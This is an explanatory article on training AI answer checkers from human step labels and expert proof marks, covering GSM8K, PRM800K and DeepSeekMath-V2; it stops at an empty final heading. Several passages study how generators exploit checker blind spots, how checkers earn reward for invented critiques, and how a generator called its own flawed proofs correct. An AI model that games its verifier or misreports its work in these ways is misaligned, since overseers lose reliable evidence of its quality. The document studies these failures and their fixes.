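# Training AI checkers on expert feedback, and the limits of human judgement

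## What is an AI checker, and why is it trained on human judgement?

An AI checker is a model that judges whether a piece of reasoning is correct. The reasoning usually comes from another model, the generator, which writes a step-by-step solution to a problem. The checker takes the problem and the solution and outputs either a verdict of right or wrong or a score, such as the probability that the solution is correct. Research papers also call checkers verifiers, reward models, judges or critics, and some call the generator a prover.

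The simplest use of a checker is to pick the best of several solutions. A generator that fails a problem on one attempt will often solve it on one of many, so developers have it write N solutions and keep the one the checker scores highest, a method called best-of-N. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of olympiad problems and then checked them itself. Picking by verdict or score raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and picking by comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%.

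A checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes a generator more likely to write the kind of solution that scored well. And it can grade, which matters when a developer wants to compare generators on more solutions than anyone has time to mark. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used one checker for all three jobs. It rewarded the generator's proofs in training, ranked candidate proofs during long searches, and graded the finished generator against its rivals on 91 in-house problems. That is economical, but a type of mistake that the checker overlooks can then slip into training and also go missing from the grades. (Mathematicians separately marked the system's competition entries.)

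### Labels on answers and labels on steps

Developers train a checker on many labelled solutions until its verdicts match the labels. Each label is a recorded verdict on a piece of reasoning. An outcome label depends only on the final answer, which a program compares with an answer key. A step label is a verdict on one step of the reasoning, and in the early work a person had to read the step to label it.

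Take the equation 10 − 2(x − 3) = 6, whose solution is x = 5. Suppose a generator writes:

1. 10 − 2x − 6 = 6
2. 4 − 2x = 6
3. 2x = 4 + 6 = 10
4. x = 5

Step 1 is wrong because −2 times −3 is +6. Step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 is wrong because 4 − 2x = 6 gives 2x = 4 − 6. The two sign errors cancel, so the answer is right and the outcome label is "correct", but a reader labelling each step would mark steps 1 and 3 as wrong. The errors cancel only because of the numbers in this equation. If the right-hand side were 8 instead of 6, the same two mistakes would give x = 6, when the solution is x = 4.

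A checker that passes this solution makes a false acceptance, meaning that it judges flawed reasoning correct. A false rejection is the opposite mistake, judging correct reasoning flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in reinforcement learning, defines the two error rates as conditional probabilities. Write r* for the verdict the designer intends and r̃ for the verdict the checker gives, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

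- false acceptance rate = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0)
- false rejection rate = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1)

The designer has to choose r*. Passing the algebra solution above is a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning, but it is not an error if only the answer matters. Many papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but not consistently. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) calls a flawed solution labelled "correct" a false positive, while *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts the acceptance of a flawed proof as a false negative.

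The share of accepted work that is flawed depends on how often the generator succeeds, as well as on the checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and the generator gets 20 proofs in 100 right. The checker accepts 18 of the 20 correct proofs and 8 of the 80 flawed ones, so almost a third of the proofs it accepts are flawed. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, much of the accepted work can be flawed even if the false acceptance rate sounds low.

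### From answer keys to human readers

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained their checker on outcome labels alone. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, and had a generator write 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems. A program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, producing about 750,000 labels without anyone having to read a solution. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the checker picked one. A model of 6 billion parameters with a checker slightly outperformed a model of 175 billion without one, a gain roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in size.

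They noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and so enter the training data as correct. They also found that generating more candidate solutions improved accuracy only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, accuracy fell, which they attributed to a wide enough search finding solutions that fool the checker.

A year later, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used the same problems to test whether feedback on the reasoning was worth collecting. Their outcome-based generators learned only from final answers, while their process-based generators learned to imitate solutions written by people. For one checker, they also collected step labels on 1,560 model solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Under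 that rule, all four steps of the algebra example would be labelled incorrect. The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

| How the generator learned | Labels behind the checker that picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
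| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward from a checker's score | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Final-answer error is nearly the same in the first three rows, but reasoning error differs. One generator rewarded only for its answers correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

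The last row used no human step labels, yet its reasoning had nearly as few errors as the rows based on imitation. Uesato and colleagues traced this to the checker. Although it was trained on outcome labels, its verdicts agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They guessed that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally, so the checker had learned to imitate step feedback by accident. They warned that this might not carry over to other subjects, since wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in school arithmetic.

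The reasoning figures are also imprecise. Two people read each solution, and the table shows the average of their error counts. For the first row, the rate is 2.1% if both readers had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough. So on about one solution in five, one reader found a mistake in school arithmetic and the other did not. The ranges for the first two rows overlap. The gap between answer-only and process-based training appears with and without a checker, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI later collected far more step labels in a dataset called PRM800K.

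### Right answers without valid arguments

Harder problems gave generators more opportunities to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When a contest problem asks for a number, a model may guess it from a few small cases without showing that the pattern holds. Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) read model solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), they found that when OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

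Dekoninck and colleagues made the comparison on contests that developers already used to rank models by final answer. Human graders checked the working in solutions that had the right answer. When a valid proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 8 percentage points, while the score of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30, to 59.5%.

The 59.5% is a share of all o3's attempts, because the measure requires both a right answer and a valid proof, although one sentence in the paper could be read as making it a share of o3's right answers. *MathArena* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the problems, supports the first reading, since it reports that o3's final-answer accuracy was 87.6%. Together, the two figures imply that about 68% of o3's right answers came with a valid proof. Gemini's final-answer accuracy was 86.2%, so a ranking by final answers alone would have shown the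 two models as nearly equal.

More recent models do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a reasoning error, but the error undermined the argument in only 2. In one of those, the question was whether a mute on a violin bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which was right only because the frequency happens to fall too. These counts aren't directly comparable with the olympiad results, because the subject differs and Yeadon and colleagues did not treat a missing justification as an error, as a strict proof grader often would. Still, for questions with a short answer, a right answer now looks like much better evidence of sound reasoning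 than it did in early 2025.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers became the dominant method for mathematical reasoning because it needs no human annotation, according to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026). But it helps only where there is a short answer, and Shao and colleagues point out that it cannot be applied to theorem proving. A proof problem gives the statement to be proved at the start, so a valid proof and a worthless one can end on the same line. In First Proof, mathematicians put ten research problems to AI systems. The organisers found that AIs could produce a confident proof of every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct, Scientific American reported. In a second round, according to Nature, the best system solved six of ten, using a panel of chatbots as checkers to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers.

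If a generator writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it. Developers have mostly relied on people to check proofs in ordinary prose and arguments in fields such as physics or medicine. Uesato and colleagues, for example, said they asked human annotators to label intermediate steps because they had no reliable program for judging them. Any careful reader can check school arithmetic, but checking an Olympiad proof takes someone who could plausibly have competed in an Olympiad.

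### Is judging easier than producing?

Paying experts to label reasoning makes sense only if they can judge work that would be much harder for them to produce. Cobbe and colleagues assumed this, calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general". Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

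Research on models as checkers partly supports this. Naik and colleagues tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, on which guessing scores 50%. The weakest model scored 76.6% and the strongest 87.7%, a small gap given how much such models differ at solving problems. So checking seems to need less capability than solving. But *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compared the two abilities in the same models on the same tasks, and found that the models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving. This held for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

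Naik and colleagues also looked at how smaller models accept bad proofs, and found two mistakes that human readers can surely make too. In some cases the checker repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. In others it supplied a missing argument itself, then passed the proof as though the argument had been there.

Sudoku is unusually easy to check, because the only test is whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. A long proof has no such list of checks, and a flaw may be in any line or in a case the proof never mentions. One real gap is enough to show that the proof is flawed, but a reader who finds no gap may have missed one. False acceptance is therefore the harder error to rule out, especially when the work draws on mathematics the reader doesn't know. It becomes harder still when the solution was chosen because it scored well with a checker, since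 searching for high scores favours whatever mistakes the checker misses.

Two equally correct solutions can differ a good deal in legibility, which is how easily a reader can check the reasoning. Graders for the Open Proof Corpus could decline to judge a proof they found too complex or convoluted, so some proofs may have no expert label to train on. Uesato and colleagues expected the choice of feedback to affect legibility. Step feedback favours reasoning that people can follow, because they have to follow it to approve it. Training on outcomes alone doesn't have this requirement, so it may produce methods that work but are hard to read.

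## How does a checker learn from labels on single reasoning steps?

PRM800K contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether a checker trained on step labels picks better solutions than one trained on outcome labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems for school pupils. In a talk about the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said they were harder than ordinary high-school coursework but easier than the American Mathematics Competitions and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

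The solutions came from a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 that the team had trained to write one step per line. The checker was another copy of GPT-4, which learned to predict the label a person would give each line.

### What a step label records

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The paper defines these labels twice, and the definitions differ. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, perhaps because it is subtly misleading, or because it is a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. The appendix, which summarises the instructions to labellers, has a stricter scheme:

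- **neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and a reader can easily verify any computation in it
- **positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution
- **negative:** any other step

A neutral step is therefore doubtful under the main text's definition, but under the appendix's it is correct but makes no progress. The released data fit the appendix's definition better. On its page for the dataset, *PRM800K*, OpenAI explains that the first step of one labelled solution is neutral because it contains no errors but makes no progress. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the dataset, also treats neutral steps as free of error.

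The appendix's rule requires a step to be easy to verify, so a true step that is hard to check counts as negative. Under the written instructions, which OpenAI released with the data, confirming a step should take no more than about 30 seconds. Labellers should mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, because the generator hasn't explained it well enough. A negative label can therefore mean that a step is false or that it is true but unclear, and the label doesn't show which. A checker trained on these labels learns to predict whether a labeller would accept a step, which depends on how clear the step is as well as whether it is true.

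This trade-off is reasonable for school mathematics, because a generator can usually break a hard step into easy ones, and the checker will favour solutions that people can follow. In research mathematics, where an expert may need an hour to confirm one correct line, the same rule would count a lot of sound reasoning as wrong.

The instructions also allow labellers to give a positive label to a sensible attempt that turns out not to lead to a solution, because the team wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts.

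### The labelling rules and the labellers

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The dataset page shows an annotated solution in which the generator wrote 16 steps to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The first two steps only announce a plan, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The labeller marked it negative, rated four alternatives to it, and stopped. The remaining 13 original steps have no labels, although many are correct statements about 20!.

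Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake, so labelling up to that point takes a person about as much work as judging the whole solution. Stopping there also keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only where the first one is. In the algebra example from the previous section, a PRM800K labeller would mark step 1 negative and leave steps 2 to 4 unlabelled.

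A solution can be wrong because it omits a case, even when every line before the answer is true. The instructions give the example of a solution to x² + x = 0 that rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Under the instructions, labellers should accept the division by x but mark the final line as bad, because the solution is incomplete without x = 0. A missing case therefore gets a negative label only at the end, and only if the labeller notices the omission.

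Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. The team worried that a reference solution would bias labellers towards one way of solving the problem, and hoped that the answer would help them sort out their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, had shown their annotators a reference solution. The answer must have helped a lot, because a labeller who passed every step of a wrong solution would reach a result that didn't match it and would know to look for a mistake.

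Before the main phase, every labeller marked 30 test problems in which researchers had already identified the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. OpenAI admitted only people who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and kept testing them by mixing 10 to 20 more such problems into each round of work. The team removed labellers whose work declined too much in quality, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

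Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from the 75% threshold that up to a quarter of the final labels may contain errors. But the threshold doesn't set a limit on the error rate. The rate could be well below a quarter, because most of those admitted presumably scored above the minimum, and a labeller who disagreed with the researchers on a borderline step wasn't necessarily wrong. It could also be higher, because the test had only 30 questions. If each question counted once, someone who would match the researchers only 65% of the time in the long run still had about a one in eight chance of passing. Lightman and colleagues report no error rate for the finished labels. Since every labeller received the same test items and the released data identify labellers by code, outsiders can at least measure how often labellers agreed with one another.

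The paper says little about who the labellers were, beyond thanking "the many data-labelers" and the team at Scale, a data-labelling company. In the talk, Lightman said OpenAI eventually found PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job like being a teaching assistant, and that labelling paid a little more. Many of the labellers had evidently studied mathematics well beyond the level of the problems.

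The labellers' time was the main constraint. The labeller of the 20! example spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on it. At that pace, labelling the roughly 100,000 solutions in the unfiltered dataset would have taken almost 8,000 hours, though one example is weak evidence for an average. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) write in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that other developers turned to automatic step labels because labelling by hand took so much work.

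### Choosing which solutions to label

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. Many alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the team chose which ones labellers would read.

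A solution with an obvious blunder teaches a checker little that it doesn't already know. The team therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which end in the wrong answer but score well with the current checker. The second phase had ten rounds, each with the same procedure:

1. The generator writes many solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and picks out the wrong ones.
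3. The current checker scores the wrong solutions, and the highest-scoring ones go to labellers.
4. The team retrains the checker on all the labels collected so far.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, so a high score shows that the checker has missed an error, which the labeller then has to find. But a solution could be among the highest-scoring and still have a low score. The checker had given the 20! solution only 0.011, so some of the labelled solutions were not convincing at all.

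Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way let a checker reach the same performance with about 2.6 times fewer labelled solutions. They couldn't afford to test this with people, so they used a simulation in which their best checker supplied the labels and a much smaller model learned from them. A weak checker scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those selected for training, 80% were the wrong solutions it rated most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. They calculated the 2.6 figure by comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results for this method and for random selection.

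The main version of that simulation chose all the solutions in one pass, while the human project retrained the checker between rounds. When the team tried retraining in the simulation, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting checkers were no better. So the estimate supports choosing convincing mistakes, but not the repeated retraining that produced most of PRM800K. In the talk, Lightman called the improvement "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

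The selection also skewed the dataset heavily towards wrong solutions. Only 13.2% of solutions in the second phase reach the right answer, against 85.1% in the first. The team deliberately added some of the correct solutions in the second phase, and others were included because the program had marked their right answers wrong. Individual steps are much better balanced. In the second phase, 74.1% of labelled steps are correct, because a flawed solution also contributes the good steps before its first mistake.

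As a result, few solutions in the dataset reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A procedure that looks for wrong answers will rarely show these to a labeller. The checker has to learn to catch bad reasoning in such solutions mostly from mistakes that led to wrong answers.

### From labels to a score

The checker reads the problem and the solution and, at the end of each step, assigns a probability to each of the three labels. Training raises the probability of the label that the person chose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the objective for the simpler case with two labels. For a solution with K labelled steps, training minimises

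loss = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to K,

where yᵢ is 1 if the labeller passed step i and 0 if not, and rᵢ is the checker's probability that step i is correct, given the problem and all the earlier steps. Suppose the checker gives a step a probability of 0.9. If the labeller passed it, the step adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. If the labeller rejected it, the step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A confident disagreement with the label costs about 22 times as much as a confident agreement, so training pushes hardest on the steps where the checker is sure and the label contradicts it.

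Best-of-N needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

They counted neutral steps as correct, so pᵢ is the probability that step i is positive or neutral. Multiplying these probabilities makes sense if each pᵢ is the chance that step i is correct given that all the earlier steps are. The stopping rule fits this reading, because labellers labelled a step only after passing all the steps before it.

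One step with a low probability is enough to give a solution a low score. If 19 steps have a probability of 0.98 and one has 0.10, the score is about 0.07. Length also lowers the score. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, even though the checker rates every step as very likely correct. A five-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores higher, at about 0.77, although the checker gives each of its steps a lower probability.

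Part of this penalty is fair, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But when a generator splits one clear line into two, its score will usually fall even though the argument is no weaker. The penalty therefore conflicts with the labelling rule, which favours small steps that are easy to verify.

The lowest step probability would avoid the problem, because it doesn't fall just because a solution is longer. Lightman and colleagues tried each method with neutral steps counted as correct and as incorrect. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, a difference of four problems in 500. Neither the length penalty nor the confusion over "neutral" made much difference on solutions this short.

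### How well it worked

To test the checkers, the team held back 500 MATH problems and generated up to 1,860 solutions to each. Each checker picked the solution it scored highest, and a program graded that solution's final answer. The team also tried majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no checker. The conference version of the paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), gives the MATH scores for all three methods. The other rows in the table are from exams released after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question. AP exams test university-level material taught in US high schools, and the AMC papers come from the American Mathematics Competitions.

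| Test | Questions | Checker trained on step labels | Checker trained on outcome labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step-trained checker did best on every test, and its lead on MATH grew with the number of candidate solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained checker got slightly worse with more candidates, as Cobbe's had on GSM8K, while the step-trained checker did not. The exam results are encouraging but rest on few questions, with one AP Calculus question worth more than two percentage points. Even so, an outcome-trained checker can be worse than no checker, since this one lost to majority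 vote on all three AP exams.

The step-trained checker still missed some errors, several of them in counting. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator's solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, giving 1/6. But once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, Bob has two balls of that colour and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the chance is 1/3. The checker accepted the flawed solution. The false step reads naturally, and spotting the error requires keeping track of what is in Bob's bag.

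The two checkers learned from different solutions, so the 5.8-point lead on MATH does not isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome-trained checker learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set that was about ten times larger than PRM800K and shared no solutions with it. Training it on PRM800K's solutions alone would also have been unfair, since almost all of them are wrong, and mixing them with random ones did not help. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were also labelled correct in the outcome-trained checker's data.

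For a fairer comparison, the team again used their best checker in place of human labellers. They trained small models on identical sets of solutions, with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large checker, up to the first mistake
- outcome labels from the large checker, which passed a solution only if it passed every step
- outcome labels from the answer key

Checkers trained on step labels performed best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large checker also produced noticeably better checkers than outcome labels from the answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute that gap to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which count as correct under the answer key. Step labels help further because they show where a solution fails. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so an outcome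 label marking another attempt wrong adds little information, and the checker still has to work out which step was wrong.

This is good evidence that the location of a mistake is useful information. It is weaker evidence about human labels, because a single model produced every step label using a fixed threshold, whereas people disagree with one another and are less accurate on some days than others.

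The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers between step labels and outcome labels. It suggests that a small set of step labels performs about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and that step labels perform better as their number grows. Uesato's team had step labels for only about a fiftieth as many solutions as PRM800K contains.

Both comparisons measured whether final answers were right, not whether the reasoning was sound, and both kept the generator fixed. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the project as training a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and argues that, at least in mathematics, this makes models both more capable and easier to align with human wishes. But the paper reports that the team did not train the generator with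 reinforcement learning. The experiments show that step labels produce a better checker for choosing among finished solutions. They did not test what happens when a generator is trained against that checker.

MATH scores no longer distinguish strong systems. Vals AI stopped testing new models on *MATH 500*, its leaderboard based on 500 MATH problems, because scores had saturated, with Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI notes that models may have been trained on the problems, which have been public for years. In 2023, reaching 78.2% took up to 1,860 attempts per problem and a checker to choose among them.

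### What made the labels possible

PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. The test solutions were also short, because the team discarded any that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 750 English words. A labeller could keep the whole argument in mind, and the generator had already divided it into lines.

The team also knew the final answer to every problem, and relied on these answers at nearly every stage of building and testing the checker. They used them to find wrong solutions automatically for people to label, to warn labellers who had missed a mistake, and to grade the finished checkers. Using such a checker requires no final answer, which is why Lightman said in the talk that checking step by step suits proofs.

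The steps were at school level, so a PhD student could confirm most of them in seconds. When someone in the audience asked about proofs, Lightman replied that recruiting people to supervise Olympiad solutions would be hard, expensive and more difficult to scale.

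## How does a checker learn from experts' marks on whole proofs?

Labelling hard proofs step by step takes a lot of expert time. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether checkers can find the wrong steps in recent models' answers to difficult open-ended problems, and it took more than 500 hours of human labour to build. Older checkers did badly on it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores each step of a solution, reached 37.3, compared with 78.3 on an earlier error-finding test.

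An expert can instead read the whole proof and give it one mark. Shao and colleagues used such marks to train the checker in DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. A single mark can take account of a missing case, which may not belong to any one line. But it doesn't show where a proof goes wrong, and Lightman's experiments suggest that labels are useful largely because they locate mistakes. DeepSeek's checker has to find the mistakes itself and write a critique listing them before it gives a score.

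### From an expert's mark to a reward

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then marked a random sample of the proofs against a rubric:

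- **1:** the proof is complete and clearly justifies every step
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or omitted details
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a severe gap, or does not address the problem

A proof can't earn full marks by citing a result from a paper unless it also proves that result.

The checker sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each critique it writes. If s is the expert's mark and s′ is the checker's score, then

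reward = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the response has the required format. If the expert gave a proof 0, the checker earns 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and nothing for scoring it 1.

This formula favours the middle score when the checker is unsure. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the expert gave 1, a 20% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 0. A score of 0.5 then earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 1 or 0 earns 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely mark. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean that the checker is unsure about the proof rather than that it found a minor error.

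### The right score for an invented reason

The reward depends on the score and ignores the critique. Take the problem of proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n, and suppose a generator writes:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. One of n − 1 and n is even, so the product is even.
3. For n = 2, 3 and 4 the values are 6, 24 and 60, which are all multiples of 3, so n³ − n is always a multiple of 3.
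4. A multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6.

The statement is true and steps 1 and 2 are fine, but step 3 draws a general conclusion from three cases. Half of the proof is missing, so an expert would probably give it 0. Suppose the checker objects that the factorisation in step 1 is wrong and scores the proof 0. The objection is false, but the checker still earns the full reward, so training makes similar critiques more likely.

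Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with what they call meta-verification, which means checking whether the problems named in a critique really exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the checker's critiques. A critique got 0 if every flaw it named was unfounded, and 0.5 if only some were. It also got 0.5 if the flaws were real but the score didn't fit them or the wording was inaccurate. Otherwise it got 1. A second model learned to predict these grades, and its grade m then multiplied the checker's reward:

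reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

For the proof above, with an expert mark of 0, the rewards would be:

| Flaw named in the critique | Checker's score | Reward without m | Grade m | Reward with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 generalises from three cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 factorises wrongly (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Meta-verification raised the average grade of the critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The higher grades suggest that the critiques became more trustworthy, but the second model gave these grades, and the checker had been trained to earn high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the checker learning what that model grades highly. Experts' grades on the new critiques would be better evidence.

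As the last row of the table shows, a critique that finds nothing wrong gets a grade of 1 even if the proof is plainly flawed, because the grading instructions cover only the flaws that a critique names. Only the expert's mark penalises a missed flaw. The grader also ignores anything favourable in a critique, so a checker that accepts a correct proof for bad reasons loses no reward. When the proof is correct, a checker can therefore earn the full reward even if it repeats an argument without testing it or fills in a missing one, the habits that Naik and colleagues observed.

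Other developers have applied the idea to images. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a second model assesses whether the fault a checker reports is really in the picture.

### Training a generator against the checker

At first, the generator's reward was simply the checker's score for its proof. But when the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. Let s now be the checker's score for the proof, s′ the generator's score for its own proof, and m the grade for the generator's critique of itself. In the required format, a response earns

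reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The generator gets a reward of 1 if the checker passes its proof and the generator also calls the proof correct. If the checker gives the proof 0, the generator gets 0.24 for accurately admitting that the proof fails and nothing for claiming that it works. The generator therefore does best by finding and repairing its mistakes before it finishes.

The formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the checker, so it rewards honesty only where the checker is accurate. If the checker misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the generator earns 1 for calling the proof correct and only 0.76 for giving it the correct score of 0.

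The team alternated between training the checker and training the generator, and an automatic labelling method replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds of revision.

### Who marked the results

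Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs from three contests:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human competitor scored 90. Experts also marked its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half. Although these gradings were unofficial, they are good evidence about the checker because its scores determined which proofs the experts saw.

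Two other results depend on the system's own checker. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and repeated revision improved proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The comparison with the other models probably overstates DeepSeekMath-V2's advantage, because its generator was trained to score well with this checker and theirs were not.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system from NVIDIA that uses the same three marks and largely the same reward, without the part for self-assessment. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own checker had estimated about 32. Three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) later marked the proofs as a jury and also gave about 32.

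The whole difference came from the proofs of two problems. The official graders gave each proof one point, while the models gave the two together about four. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The error was small, but models from four companies overscored the same proofs, so their agreement didn't show that the score was right.

The NVIDIA system accepted a proof only if 16 separate judgements all gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, using the jury's marks as the standard. Of the 25 proofs it accepted, the jury gave 23 full marks, took one point off another, and gave the last one 0 because a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The rule also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements would have reduced that to 59%, but raised the false acceptance rate from 1% to 17%. The researchers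 kept the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search with a bad proof, while a false rejection only prolongs it.

### How often the reasons match the experts'

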